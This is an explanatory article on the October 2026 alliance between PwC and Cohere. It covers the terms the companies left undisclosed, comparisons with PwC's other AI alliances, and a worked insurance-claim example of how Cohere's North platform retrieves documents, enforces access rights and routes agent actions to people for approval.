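# The PwC and Cohere enterprise AI alliance

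## What PwC and Cohere announced

The PwC and Cohere enterprise AI alliance is an agreement between PwC, one of the world's four largest accounting and consulting networks, and Cohere, an artificial intelligence company in Toronto. Together they will sell and install AI in large public and private organisations, which the software trade calls enterprises. They announced the agreement on Monday 5 October 2026. PwC and Cohere's *Cohere and PwC partner to accelerate secure enterprise AI adoption* describes it as a "global alliance, launching first in Canada". Such an alliance is a standing agreement, usually with no shared company and no exclusivity.

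Cohere contributes its AI models, its search software, and North, a platform on which an organisation can build and run AI systems that carry out tasks. Cohere released a new version, North 2, on the same day, as MobileSyrup reported in *Cohere rolls out Enterprise AI platform North 2* (2026). PwC contributes people who know particular industries, their risks and regulations, and how to change the way a large organisation works. Together they offer to identify the uses of AI that are worth paying for, connect the software to a client's data and existing systems, and set up the rules and controls for running it. PwC is acting largely as a systems integrator, a firm that clients pay to fit bought software into their existing systems.

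PwC and Cohere listed five uses: enterprise search, knowledge access, deep research, decision support and task automation. They said the software can run in a private cloud (computing capacity set aside for a single client), on-premises (on the client's own machines) or in an air-gapped environment (machines with no connection to outside networks). Cohere's version of the announcement covers this in three paragraphs, ends with a link to a longer PwC release and quotes no executive from either company.

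### The basic terms

A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to continue any text it receives, one small piece at a time. It answers questions the same way. It has no information about a particular company's contracts, customers or internal rules unless someone supplies it. Organisations usually do this through retrieval, in which separate software finds the relevant passages in their own documents and gives them to the model along with the question.

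An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as search, databases or email. The model produces a request, for example to look up a customer's record. The surrounding software runs it and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next step. The cycle repeats until the task is finished, a person stops it, or it reaches a preset limit. North is an agentic platform, meaning software for building, running, setting permissions for and monitoring agents across an organisation.

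PwC and Cohere did not define their five uses, but an insurance claim for water damage can show what the terms usually mean. Enterprise search finds the customer's policy among millions of files. Knowledge access lets an employee ask in plain language whether the policy covers burst pipes and get an answer drawn from the document. Deep research produces a report from many sources, perhaps on ten years of similar claims. Decision support recommends paying or refusing, with reasons, and an employee decides. Task automation has an agent open the file, write to the customer and arrange the payment. The uses overlap, and a single agent might do all of them, but they differ a good deal in risk. A poor search result wastes an employee's time, while an agent with permission to make payments can send money to the wrong person.

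The alliance's main commercial promise, made in the subtitle of the announcement, is to help clients "move from pilots to production". A pilot is a limited trial. The insurer might let twenty claims handlers use the software on old claims for three months, with someone checking every answer, and could switch it off at the end without harming anyone. Production is routine use that real work depends on. It requires live data, permissions for each employee, a record of what the software did, staff to repair it and a plan for when it fails, and much of that is work for an integrator.

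A project is in production rather than a pilot when people's work depends on it, however many users it has. A team of three that settles real claims with an agent every day is in production, while an assistant given to all 50,000 of a bank's employees would effectively be a pilot if nobody's work depended on it. The distinction matters when reading announcements because a supplier can truthfully report a wide rollout whether or not anyone relies on the product.

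### PwC

PwC is the second largest of the "Big Four" accounting and consulting groups, behind Deloitte and ahead of EY and KPMG. The Irish Times reported in *PwC revenue growth trails Deloitte and EY* (2026) that it had revenue of $60.2 billion in the year to 30 June 2026 and almost 370,000 people at year end. Advisory work, which includes consulting, brought in $25.8 billion, or about 43% of revenue, compared with $20.5 billion for audit and $13.9 billion for tax. Advisory growth slowed to 3% from 4.5% the year before. The newspaper attributed part of the consulting industry's difficulty to uncertainty over how AI fits into clients' existing IT systems. The alliance appeals to PwC because it offers to fit AI into those systems.

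PwC consists of separate national firms that share a name, methods and certain common policies, because many countries require accounting firms to be locally owned and independent. A coordinating body, PricewaterhouseCoopers International Limited, develops policy on matters such as strategy, brand, risk and quality. It serves no clients and does not own the firms. Neither the coordinating body nor any member firm can commit another firm to anything, and each firm is liable only for its own actions.

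This structure limits what "global" can mean in the announcement. If the Canadian firm signed the agreement, the German and Japanese firms do not have to sell North or train anyone to install it. The name "PwC" does not identify the signatory, since it can refer to one firm, several or the whole network, and Cohere's version of the announcement uses it without qualification. The alliance can become global if national firms adopt it one after another, or if the coordinating body makes it part of a common approach. The second route has become more plausible lately. PwC is increasingly imposing common working practices and sharing resources between its firms, according to The Irish Times' *PwC UK boss Marco Amitrano wins bigger role in international shake-up* (2026).

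PwC Canada is the firm that matters for now. It has more than 6,500 partners and staff, under 2% of the network's people, and works in audit and assurance, tax and legal, deals and consulting (PwC Canada, 2026). In assurance, an independent professional examines a system or statement and issues a formal opinion or certificate. Domenic Marino, who previously led the firm's deals business, became its chief executive on 1 July 2026, three months before the alliance. Kenneth Stoneham leads consulting, the business closest to the work in the announcement, and Annie Veillet is chief technology officer.

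### Cohere

Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang founded Cohere in 2019, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T partnership with Cohere sets the stage for responsible AI*. Gomez is chief executive of the company, which develops its own language models, along with models for search, speech, code and translation. It sells them to businesses and governments rather than consumers, which is partly why few people outside the industry know its name. In August 2025, its business partners included Oracle, Dell, the Canadian bank RBC, Bell, Fujitsu and SAP, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025).

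Cohere has more than 800 employees, about an eighth of the headcount of PwC Canada alone. It has worked to win government business, and BetaKit's *Cohere to open third Canadian office in Ottawa* records a memorandum of understanding with the federal government on AI in the public service and a contract with the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency. Cohere presents itself to such customers as a supplier of sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state or organisation can run without depending on, or being exposed to, a foreign power or supplier. Definitions differ on what this requires. Cohere's position is also changing, since its merger with the German company Aleph Alpha was in its final stages in November, according to BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026).

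Cohere published the most recent figures on its business in a press release of 29 October 2026 about a new round of funding. Cohere (2026) reported 300 customers, twenty times as many as a year earlier. It also said its annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of the subscriptions in force at a given date, grew by 165% in the year to the end of September.

Growth of 165% means that ARR reached 2.65 times its earlier level, but Cohere did not publish that level. The same percentage would describe growth from $10 million to $26.5 million or from $100 million to $265 million, and those companies would be very different suppliers to depend on. The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, cited a Reuters report that Cohere was bringing in revenue at a rate of US$35 million a year when investors valued it at US$5 billion, but that figure is too old to serve as the base for the 165%.

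The two growth figures are also hard to reconcile. If they cover the same customers and roughly the same twelve months, customer numbers rose twentyfold while subscriptions rose 2.65-fold, so the average customer now pays about 13% of what it did a year ago. That could happen if most of the new customers are small or have started with small contracts, such as pilots. The gap could also come from how Cohere counts customers. A twentyfold rise to 300 implies only 15 customers a year earlier, which is low for a company that already had so many large partners in 2025, so Cohere may be counting only the customers of some products. It did not define "customer", so the figures don't show which explanation is right.

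That press release lists PwC as a customer, alongside RBC, TD Bank, Bell Canada, Fujitsu and others, so PwC both buys Cohere's technology and helps sell it. This is not unusual, and it can be useful, because consultants who have used a product in their own firm know its faults before they install it for someone else. But PwC's purchases are weaker evidence of demand than those of a bank with nothing to gain from Cohere's sales. Cohere did not disclose what PwC buys, how many of its people use it, or whether it became a customer before the alliance or through it. The release does not mention the alliance, which was three weeks old by then.

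### What the companies left out

The announcement contains a description of what PwC and Cohere can do for clients and almost nothing about what they have agreed to do for each other. The journalist Alina Maria Stan (2026), in *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada*, pointed out on the technology news site The Next Web that the companies gave no client, contract value or timetable. Cohere's version leaves several other matters open as well:

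- There is no number of consultants whom PwC will train or assign to the work, and no mention of a joint team or office.
- There is nothing on exclusivity, in either direction.
- Canada comes first, but no country comes second.
- No industry appears by name, although PwC's knowledge of industries is part of the offer.
- There are no commercial terms, such as whether PwC will resell Cohere's software or only charge for its own consultants' time.

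Companies often keep prices and contract values private, and a new alliance may have no client to name, but both partners have been more specific about other alliances in the same year. When PwC (2026) expanded its alliance with Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, in May, it committed to train and certify 30,000 of its people, announced a joint centre and named the US health system Advocate Health as a client. Some of the extra detail is natural because that alliance already existed. Cohere's partnership with the Canadian software company OpenText is a closer comparison because it was new in September. OpenText (2026) said that it would act as a reseller and that it expected the joint product to reach clients in early 2027. The PwC and Cohere announcement gives no such date, so outsiders cannot judge whether the alliance is behind schedule.

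By early December 2026, neither company appears to have named a client for the alliance, a second country or a financial target. On 17 November, after the PwC announcement, HCLTech (2026), an Indian technology services company with more than 230,000 people, became one of Cohere's preferred global systems integrators in Canada and Germany. HCLTech and Cohere will begin with insurance, financial services and manufacturing, with uses such as assessing insurance claims under the rules of the right jurisdiction. PwC therefore has a competitor for installing Cohere's software in the only country where the PwC alliance has started.

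## What an alliance between a consulting firm and an AI company is

An alliance is a standing agreement to sell and deliver together, and it usually leaves each partner free to sign similar agreements with the other's competitors. This is presumably why Cohere could add HCLTech as an integrator in Canada six weeks after announcing its alliance with PwC.

The word "alliance" has no fixed legal meaning. Companies use it for anything from a promise to introduce each other to clients to a joint team with its own budget, and they seldom publish the contract that would show which they mean. Resale contracts, distribution agreements, joint ventures and equity stakes have more definite meanings, and Cohere or its competitors have recently made deals of each kind.

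### Resale, distribution, joint ventures and equity stakes

In a resale contract, a partner sells the supplier's software to its own customers, normally buying at a discount and keeping the difference as its margin. The September partnership between OpenText and Cohere includes a resale arrangement (OpenText and Cohere, 2026). OpenText will offer its more than 120,000 business clients products built on Cohere's technology, either on the clients' own machines or through OpenText's cloud. A reseller earns a margin only on what it sells, so it has a direct reason to push a particular product, whereas a consultancy without a resale contract can earn its fees whichever supplier the client picks.

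A distributor is one step further from the customer than a reseller. It supplies resellers and handles the purchasing paperwork for a whole class of buyers. Carahsoft, a Virginia company that sells technology to American governments, took on this role for Cohere in July 2026. Cohere and Carahsoft (2026) said that public agencies could buy North through Carahsoft's resellers and through purchasing contracts that Carahsoft already holds, including one run by NASA. An agency can order under such a contract without negotiating a new one, but it still needs someone to fit North into its work.

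A joint venture is a new company that its founders own together. In May 2026 Anthropic formed one with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. According to Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026), its engineers will build systems on Claude for mid-sized organisations such as community banks and regional health systems. *Anthropic Just Unveiled a $1.5 Billion AI Joint Venture* (Small, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic and the two investment firms were each putting in about $300 million and Goldman Sachs $150 million. Unlike partners in an alliance, partners who have spent that much cannot quietly let the project lapse.

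The venture also does work that consultancies do. *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presented it as a challenge to them. Anthropic responded that PwC, Accenture, Deloitte and similar firms would continue to lead the work for the largest enterprises, while the new company would serve smaller ones.

A partner with an equity stake owns part of the other company and gains when that company grows, even through sales the partner had no part in. Bell Canada, the telecommunications company, began with an ordinary commercial agreement. In July 2025 it became Cohere's preferred provider of computing infrastructure in Canada, and Cohere became Bell's preferred domestic provider of language models and agent software, according to RCR Wireless' *Bell, Cohere partner on sovereign AI solutions in Canada* (2025). Fifteen months later, Bell Ventures became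 a shareholder when Cohere sought up to C$7 billion from investors at a valuation of C$35.7 billion (Cohere, 2026).

As far as the public record shows, the agreement between PwC and Cohere is only an alliance. They announced no new company or investment, and they did not say whether PwC would resell North. The categories can overlap. OpenText's agreement with Cohere covers both joint product development and resale, and PwC's alliance with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, includes a resale contract.

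### Who gets paid

A client that hires PwC to install North pays Cohere a licence fee, typically every year for as long as it uses the software, and pays PwC for advice and installation, mostly for its consultants' time. If PwC also resells the software, the client pays the licence fee to PwC, which keeps a margin and sends the rest to Cohere. Suppliers sometimes pay towards their partners' costs. Anthropic, for example, says it funds programmes and teams to support the consultancies that install Claude.

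A client may not be able to tell how its payment is divided between the consulting firm and the AI company. For example, PwC offers a starter pack for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, that combines licences with risk assessments, workshops and help getting started. A client that pays one price for the pack has no obvious way to tell how much goes to OpenAI.

Cohere has explained its side of such alliances in any detail only once, in 2024, when Vinod Devan, then its head of partnerships, spoke to the journalist Murad Hemmadi about its agreements with the consultancies McKinsey and Accenture. Devan said Cohere charged the same whether a customer bought directly or through a consultancy, though the consultancies could set their own terms with their clients. Hemmadi (2024) reported in *Cohere taps consulting giants McKinsey, Accenture to help push generative AI products*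 that McKinsey declined to disclose its share of the revenue and that Accenture had not yet agreed on one.

If Cohere's price is the same by either route, a reseller's margin comes out of Cohere's revenue unless the reseller adds its own charge. When a sale goes through both a distributor and a reseller, as in the Carahsoft agreement, both need a margin. Cohere does not appear to have said since 2024 whether it still charges one price.

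Devan also predicted that most of Cohere's revenue would come through partners within three years, by mid-2027. "Partners" included cloud providers and companies that build Cohere's models into their own products, as well as consultancies. Cohere has signed many more partners since then, but when it reported its growth in October 2026, it did not separate direct sales from partner sales, so outsiders cannot tell how close partner sales are to a majority.

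### A worked example

The Canadian government's innovation department bought North directly from Cohere for C$965,790 for the twelve months from 31 March 2026, according to CanadaBuys' *PR22111*, a notice on the federal purchasing site. Hemmadi (2026) reported in April that up to 1,400 of the department's staff would get access. If all 1,400 do, and the two figures cover the same deployment, the department is paying about C$690 per person per year, or more if fewer people use it.

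The licence price in the rest of this example is the one above, rounded up to C$700, and the other figures are invented. A Canadian insurer hires PwC to install North. In the first year, 500 employees use it in a pilot while PwC connects it to the insurer's systems. The pilot succeeds, and 2,000 employees use North in the second and third years. PwC charges C$2.5 million in the first year, C$1 million in the second for extending the system, and C$400,000 in the third for support.

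| Invented figures, C$ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for North | 0.35 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 3.15 |
| PwC's fees | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 3.90 |
| Total cost to the insurer | 2.85 | 2.40 | 1.80 | 7.05 |

If PwC only advises and installs, it earns C$3.9 million and Cohere earns C$3.15 million. If PwC also resells the licences and keeps a 20% margin, C$630,000 moves from Cohere to PwC. PwC then earns C$4.53 million and Cohere C$2.52 million, while the insurer pays the same.

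When each company gets paid matters more than its margin. If the insurer stops after the pilot, PwC has collected 64% of the fees it would have earned over three years, while Cohere has collected only 11% of its licence revenue. Cohere therefore has much more to lose if the pilot never reaches production. If the insurer stays and nothing else changes, total licence payments overtake PwC's total fees by the end of the fourth year. Different numbers would change these results, but the pattern is common in business software because most installation work is finished early, while licence payments recur.

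These are revenues, not profits. PwC has to pay a team of consultants for each new client. Cohere can license the same software again at a much lower extra cost, but it first has to recover the cost of developing its models, which in 2024 could be tens of millions of dollars per model. That is one reason Cohere, McKinsey and Accenture wanted, as they told Hemmadi, to turn systems built for one client into products they could sell to many.

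### Cohere's other consulting partners

PwC is at least the third large consulting firm to partner with Cohere. In July 2023 Cohere began working with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI business. McKinsey said the two would build generative AI into clients' operations, redesign business processes and train employees. Accenture followed in March 2024 with an agreement that covered Cohere's language model Command and its search software (McKay, *Accenture Partners with Cohere to Accelerate Enterprise AI Adoption*).

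Both agreements produced software. Cohere and McKinsey built a shopping assistant for a luxury retailer they would not name. It searches the shop's stock for requests such as a handmade item by a French designer. McKinsey also used Cohere's models in a tool that helped its staff with research and proposals, and Accenture used Command to summarise financial results for its treasury team. By July 2024, according to Devan, the number of possible deals with consulting partners had "grown multiple-fold", but none of the companies would give a figure.

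HCLTech's agreement of November 2026 is more specific than PwC's, since it names a second country and the first industries. HCLTech and Cohere also intend to build products together for particular industries, as well as installing North for individual clients. But HCLTech is only "one of" Cohere's preferred integrators, so Cohere can appoint others. HCLTech also published no staffing figure, sales target or payment terms.

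A Canadian organisation that wants North can now buy it directly from Cohere, as the innovation department did, or hire PwC or HCLTech to install it. Bell also offers North from its own data centres and has an advisory business, Ateko, that helps customers use it. PwC does not appear to have exclusive rights to the software, so its advantage over these competitors has to come from its knowledge of clients and their regulators.

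### PwC's other AI alliances

PwC has alliances with several much larger American suppliers. The oldest agreement that is still relevant to its AI business is with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing company. PwC (2023) described it as a three-year agreement across 16 countries, including Canada, that would deliver about US$800 million "in value to clients". On 30 November 2026 PwC (2026) announced another three-year agreement with AWS. They will set up a unit called the Intelligent Cloud Group, which will update clients' software, build agents into their work and then run the systems. Umesh (2026), in *PwC partners with AWS to turn enterprise AI into commercial results*, listed the five countries where the unit will start, which do not include Canada. The railway company Norfolk Southern is an early client, according to Dina (2026), in *PwC and AWS form a new group to put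 AI agents*.

PwC's alliance with OpenAI began in May 2024, when its British and American firms bought ChatGPT Enterprise and became its largest user and first reseller, according to PwC (2024). Outlook Business' *PwC to Roll Out ChatGPT Enterprise For Over 100,000 Employees* reported that the rollout covered 75,000 employees in the United States and 26,000 in Britain. PwC committed its own money before it knew how many clients would follow. Two years later the companies began developing agents for finance departments. PwC (2026) said that they were building one for procurement inside OpenAI's finance department, so that they could learn from it before selling the approach to others.

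The main commitment in PwC's alliance with Anthropic is training. In May 2026, PwC promised to train and certify 30,000 of its American staff on Claude, and to give Claude to its workforce worldwide in stages. In April, PwC and Google Cloud set up a centre for Gemini Enterprise, Google's platform for agents in large organisations. PwC (2026) said the centre would have a team working only on Google's products, but did not give the team's size. The alliance with Palantir, an American data software company, is the most similar to the Cohere announcement because it has few details that outsiders can measure. In September, PwC (2026) named three areas of work, including a joint platform for mergers and acquisitions, but gave no staffing figure or contract value.

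| Partner and date | Where it applies or starts | What outsiders can count | Named client |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, September 2023 | 16 countries | Three years; US$800 million of "value" | Wyndham |
| OpenAI, May 2024 | US and UK | About 101,000 licences for PwC's staff | None |
| Google Cloud, April 2026 | Not stated | More than 30 agents that PwC has built | None |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | US first | 30,000 staff to train and certify | Advocate Health |
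| Palantir, September 2026 | US firm | Three areas of work | None |
| Cohere, October 2026 | Canada first | Nothing beyond the five listed uses | None |
| AWS, November 2026 | US, UK, Germany, Australia, India | Three years; one new business unit | Norfolk Southern |

Companies in these alliances usually don't disclose the financial terms. Reid (2026), in *PwC, Anthropic Collaborate on Enterprise AI Plugins*, reported undisclosed terms for an earlier stage of the Anthropic alliance in February. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI to Test Agentic AI Finance Tools In-House With PwC's Help* (2026) reported the same for PwC's work with OpenAI on finance agents, and neither PwC nor AWS put a value on their latest agreement. Outsiders can therefore infer very little from the lack of a contract value in the Cohere announcement. The announcement also omits staff numbers, duration and clients, which is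 more informative because PwC has published at least one of these for most of its other large partners.

The numbers are not equally useful. PwC did not explain how it would measure "value to clients", so PwC or AWS could count any number of benefits towards the US$800 million, and nobody agreed to pay that sum. PwC can count certified staff exactly, but it gave no deadline for reaching 30,000, and a certificate is evidence of training rather than successful projects. The ChatGPT Enterprise licences were the firmest of these commitments because PwC had to buy them.

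Cohere's alliance should not need to match these figures to be serious. PwC Canada has just over 6,500 people, so it could not train 30,000. That target is about 8% of PwC's global workforce, and the same share of the Canadian firm would be roughly 530 people. Even a promise to train 50 consultants on North would have given outsiders something to check. PwC's competitors also publish such figures. Dina noted that KPMG gave all 276,000 of its staff access to Claude in June 2026, and that Accenture and Google Cloud set up a unit in September to place 1,000 engineers with clients.

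### Why each side might want the deal

Cohere needs access to large organisations that it would otherwise take years to win as customers. Devan told Hemmadi in 2024 that consultancies gave Cohere reach it "would not be able to achieve" alone, particularly in industries that are slow to adopt new technology, such as government, finance and healthcare. PwC already advises many such organisations and has staff to install Cohere's software. Cohere has about 800 employees worldwide, and an engineer who spends a year fitting North into one bank's systems is unavailable to work on the product.

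Investors valued Cohere at US$6.8 billion in August 2025, according to BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses*, and at C$35.7 billion in its October 2026 round. Cohere has to grow quickly to justify the higher figure, and partners let it sell in more places without hiring a sales force for each. It also looks for partners that serve the customers it wants. When the OpenText deal was announced, Cohere's head of partnerships, Michael McMillan, said the two companies had the "exact same customer profile", namely governments and highly regulated industries, as BetaKit's *Cohere and OpenText partner on Canadian agentic AI stack for enterprises* reported.

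The alliance gives PwC a Canadian supplier alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Palantir and AWS, which are all American. Some Canadian clients, especially in the public sector, would prefer a domestic company or need software that can run on their own machines. Without Cohere or a similar supplier, PwC might lose that work. The alliance also fits a plan that PwC had already described. In December 2025, Patrick Pugh, who leads PwC's alliances, told Channel Insider that the firm would look in 2026 for rising companies that could complement its larger partners (*PwC Alliances Head on AWS Partnership, Enterprise AI & More*, 2025).

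Being one of PwC's many partners is a disadvantage for Cohere. A consultant who has trained on Claude and uses ChatGPT every day will know those products best, and may well suggest them to a client who has no firm preference. Cohere therefore has to win consultants' attention before it can compete for the client. PwC's many alliances can also create conflicts of interest, since a client may expect neutral advice from a firm that earns money by selling particular products.

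### Whether such alliances are cheap to announce

An alliance with no exclusivity, spending commitment or staffing target requires little from its partners beyond the time spent negotiating it, and both get publicity immediately. The AI company can tell customers and investors that it has a famous consultancy as a partner, and the consultancy can show that it knows the newest technology. If no client ever signs, neither has to admit failure, because neither promised anything that outsiders could measure.

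The number of these agreements supports the sceptics. By July 2024, a year after partnering with Cohere, McKinsey also had partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic, the French company Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, now Cohere's merger partner. Ben Ellencweig, the McKinsey partner in charge of alliances, told Hemmadi that there was "no shortage of proposals to collaborate". PwC announced another alliance in March 2025, with C3 AI, an American maker of business AI software (PwC, 2025). If a consultancy can have an alliance with nearly every supplier, an alliance is weak evidence of how good the supplier is or how much work the two will do together.

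Consultancies reply that their clients want a choice of models. A hospital may need one that runs on its own machines, while a software company may want the strongest model for writing code, and an adviser tied to a single supplier would serve one of them badly. When PwC expanded its work with Google Cloud, Pugh called Google's Gemini Enterprise "another valuable capability in the toolkit". PwC has also built software, called agent OS, to connect agents from different suppliers, which would be of little use if each client bought everything from one supplier. Raj Nair, chief information officer of the American health insurer WellSense, gave the wide selection of models as one reason for working with PwC and AWS. But he said so in a PwC press release (2024), and PwC would be unlikely to quote a client who disagreed.

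The reply gives a good reason for alliances to be non-exclusive, but it does not explain why an alliance should contain no commitments. A firm can offer many suppliers' products and still commit people to each supplier. For its Google Cloud alliance, PwC has a team that works only on Google's products, while colleagues sell those of Google's competitors. PwC and Cohere could have announced a team for North without limiting any client's choice. They may not have done so because the alliance was new or because PwC Canada is small, or they may not have agreed on how many people to commit.

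A sale can follow even a vague agreement. In August 2025 Cohere signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding with the Canadian government. BetaKit reported that the government had awarded no contract under it at the time. Seven months later the innovation department began paying for Cohere's North platform. The memorandum may have helped, but the department's technology staff had been testing Cohere's models before the signing, so the sale might have happened anyway.

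## How the North platform does a piece of work

North, the platform that PwC will install, connects language models to an organisation's files and applications. Cohere first offered it to a limited group of customers in January 2025, starting with RBC (Hemmadi, 2025, *Cohere launches AI agent-builder system for businesses, starting with RBC*). Bell and Dell were also using it by the general release that August (Pique Newsmagazine, *Cohere's agentic AI platform North gets wide release*).

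In an invented example, a homeowner in Ontario reports that a pipe burst on 9 November 2026 and flooded her finished basement. A contractor estimates that repairs will cost C$18,400. An adjuster, the employee who works out what the insurer owes, asks an agent in North to assess the claim. The policy covers burst pipes, and the customer pays the first C$1,000. When the policy renewed in July 2026, the insurer cut its limit for water damage in basements from C$25,000 to C$10,000, so the right payment is C$10,000.

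Cohere sells most of the parts that handle such a request under separate names.

| Step | Cohere product | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Connect to company systems | North, Compass | The agent can reach the claims system and policy library |
| Turn files into usable text | Compass, Parse | A scanned estimate becomes text and tables |
| Turn text into vectors | Embed | Each policy passage becomes a list of numbers |
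| Store and search passages | Compass | A search returns about 100 candidates |
| Reorder the candidates | Rerank | The burst-pipe clause moves to the top |
| Write the answer | Command, or another company's model | The adjuster gets a recommendation with citations |
| Call tools, wait for approval | North | The agent prepares a payment and a person releases it |

### How North differs from a chatbot, a search engine and workflow software

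A search engine would give the adjuster a list of documents about burst pipes. A basic chatbot would write an answer, but the adjuster would still have to open the claims system and arrange the payment. Fixed workflow software would take the claim through steps a designer set in advance, such as checking that the customer has paid her premium and sending any claim above C$5,000 to a senior colleague. It does the same thing every time, which makes it easy to test, but it gets stuck on claims its designer did not foresee.

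An agent chooses its next step based on what it has found so far. For example, if the contractor's estimate has no date, the agent can search the adjuster's email for the original message.

North includes agents, chat, search and, since July 2026, a workflow builder called Automations, so a project on North may not involve an agent. In Cohere's *Introducing North Automations* (2026), a marketing manager describes how North turns a plain-language question into a database query, runs the query and answers the question. If those steps always come in the same order, this is a fixed workflow that uses a language model, rather than an agent. A client can test every branch of a fixed workflow, but an agent may take a route that nobody has tried, so the client has to run it on many sample cases.

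Agents that do a whole piece of work are still a small share of the AI tools available. BetaKit cited a Cohere study of nearly 700,000 AI tools in public directories, of which only 2.6% carried out an occupational task rather than just providing information. Cohere sells software for such tasks, so it benefits if buyers think few other products can do them.

### Preparing the documents

North first needs a connector to each system that holds relevant information. Cohere supplies connectors for common products, including Slack and Microsoft's SharePoint and OneDrive (Riley, 2026, *Cohere unveils North 2 AI agent platform with rebuilt orchestration*). An insurer's claims system is likely to need a custom connector, which North accepts through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking language models to other software. A connector also has to retrieve the right files, handle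 inconsistent formats and respect permissions (Sacra, *Connectors Are Key to Enterprise Search*). A client would hire PwC for this kind of work.

Many of the insurer's files are scans, spreadsheets and slides. Compass, Cohere's search system, can extract their text. Cohere also sells Parse, a separate extraction model designed to preserve tables, reading order and the position of each element on the page. Mistakes at this stage carry through to the finished work. If the software misreads C$18,400 as C$1,840, a better language model won't correct it.

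Search software then typically divides long documents into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Embed 5, which Cohere released on 30 September 2026, produces vectors of 2,048 numbers by default. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, so a question about a burst pipe can match a clause on "sudden escape of water" even though they share no important words.

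One common measure of similarity, which Embed supports, is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the question's vector, d is the passage's vector, and the bars mean length. If each vector had only two numbers, the question might be (0.8, 0.6) and the burst-pipe clause (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, so their similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. A clause about empty houses, at (0, 1), scores 0.6, so it ranks lower in the results.

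Compass stores the vectors in an index, which it can search without rereading every document. Compass uses Embed and Rerank, according to the software reseller SoftwareOne. Dataconomy (2025) reported that North ran on Compass and a version of Command when it became generally available.

### Searching within the adjuster's access rights

A quick search using embeddings picks out candidate passages, and a slower, more precise reranking model then scores them. The embedding model computes each passage's vector before the adjuster asks a question, so the vector cannot reflect what the adjuster wants to know. The reranker reads the question and a passage together and scores how well they match. VentureBeat reported that Cohere designed Rerank 4 this way to pick up subtle relationships that embeddings can miss. Reading every passage in the library for every question would take too long, so the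 reranker sees only the candidates and cannot recover a passage that the quick search left out. *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* (2026) used an earlier Cohere model, Rerank 3.5, to narrow 100 passages from banks' financial statements to the few most relevant.

Cohere released Rerank 5 on 21 October, two weeks after North 2, and made it available to all North users. It can pick out the relevant sentences in a long document, so the language model has less text to process. According to *Cohere 推出 Rerank 5 重排模型* (李, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, the model's scores also approximate the probability that a document is useful, and the recommended cut-off for the more accurate version is about 0.5. If every candidate scores below the cut-off, North could tell the adjuster that it found nothing relevant. Without a cut-off, the language model might write an answer from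 the least bad passages.

Access rights limit the search from the start. The adjuster can open the customer's home policy, the claim file and the contractor's estimate, but not the same customer's disability claim or the fraud team's file on the contractor. An agent working for her should not retrieve those last two either. Compass controls access by role and by individual document, according to Cohere's *Compass points the way to useful business insights*.

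Other suppliers have explained in more detail how such controls can work. Notion's *Enterprise search security* recommends copying each file's access list into the index, refreshing it continuously and checking it at every search. DataRobot's *Introducing ACL Hydration* describes a system that stores permissions separately, so changes take effect without rebuilding the index. If the index has outdated permissions, an adjuster who has changed teams may still be able to search files that the claims system no longer lets her open.

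Correct permissions can also leave an answer incomplete with no sign that anything is missing. If the fraud team suspects the contractor of inflating estimates, neither the adjuster nor her agent will learn this from North. The insurer needs software or staff with access to the fraud files to run a separate check before payment.

### Answering, acting and asking for approval

Command, Cohere's family of language models, receives the adjuster's question with the selected passages and writes a recommendation. North attaches citations to its answers, so the adjuster can check each statement against the clause it cites. A citation does not show that the passage was the right one to use.

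Command depends heavily on those passages. The testing company Artificial Analysis tested Command A+, the version Cohere released in May 2026, on factual questions. The company's *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026) reports that the model answered only 9% correctly but ranked first for avoiding made-up answers, with a score of 86%. If the 86% is the share of the remaining questions that the model declined to answer, it answered about 9 of every 100 questions correctly and 13 incorrectly, and declined the other 78, which would fit its overall score of −4. Reluctance to guess is useful in insurance, but the test did not measure how often the model misreads a policy it is given.

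The agent needs a harness to do more than answer questions. The harness is the software that runs the model's tool calls and tracks the task. It can also block a call, such as one to open the fraud team's file, according to Cohere's *Agent Harness*. Nick Frosst told The Logic that Cohere focuses its models' reasoning on choosing tools for a task, whereas some competitors emphasise scores in mathematics and advanced knowledge.

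In this example, the agent looks up the policy, reads the estimate, calculates the payment and drafts a letter. The insurer might set these rules:

| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Read the policy, claim file and estimate | The agent, within the adjuster's access rights |
| Calculate a payment and draft a letter | The agent |
| Ask the contractor for a missing invoice | The agent, using a standard message |
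| Send the decision, or pay up to C$15,000 | The adjuster |
| Pay more than C$15,000, or refuse a claim | A senior adjuster |

Cohere provides the tools to enforce such rules, but the client has to write them. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's North 2 puts AI agents on a budget* that North's autonomy policies restrict agents to authorised actions and send critical decisions to a person. The insurer still has to define "critical", and a consultant who knows insurance regulation could help. Google Cloud also lets software pause until a person supplies missing information or gives permission to continue.

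### Confident wrong answers

Suppose the policy library still contains the 2024 edition of the insurer's home policy. Its clause on basements is identical to the current one except for the limit, so Embed gives the two almost the same vector and Rerank almost the same score. Both are relevant to the question, but only the current one applies to this customer. If the agent uses the old edition, it recommends C$17,400 instead of C$10,000, with a working citation to a real company document. A senior adjuster would review that payment because it is above C$15,000. She would catch the mistake if she checked the edition, but not if she only checked that the citation matched the answer.

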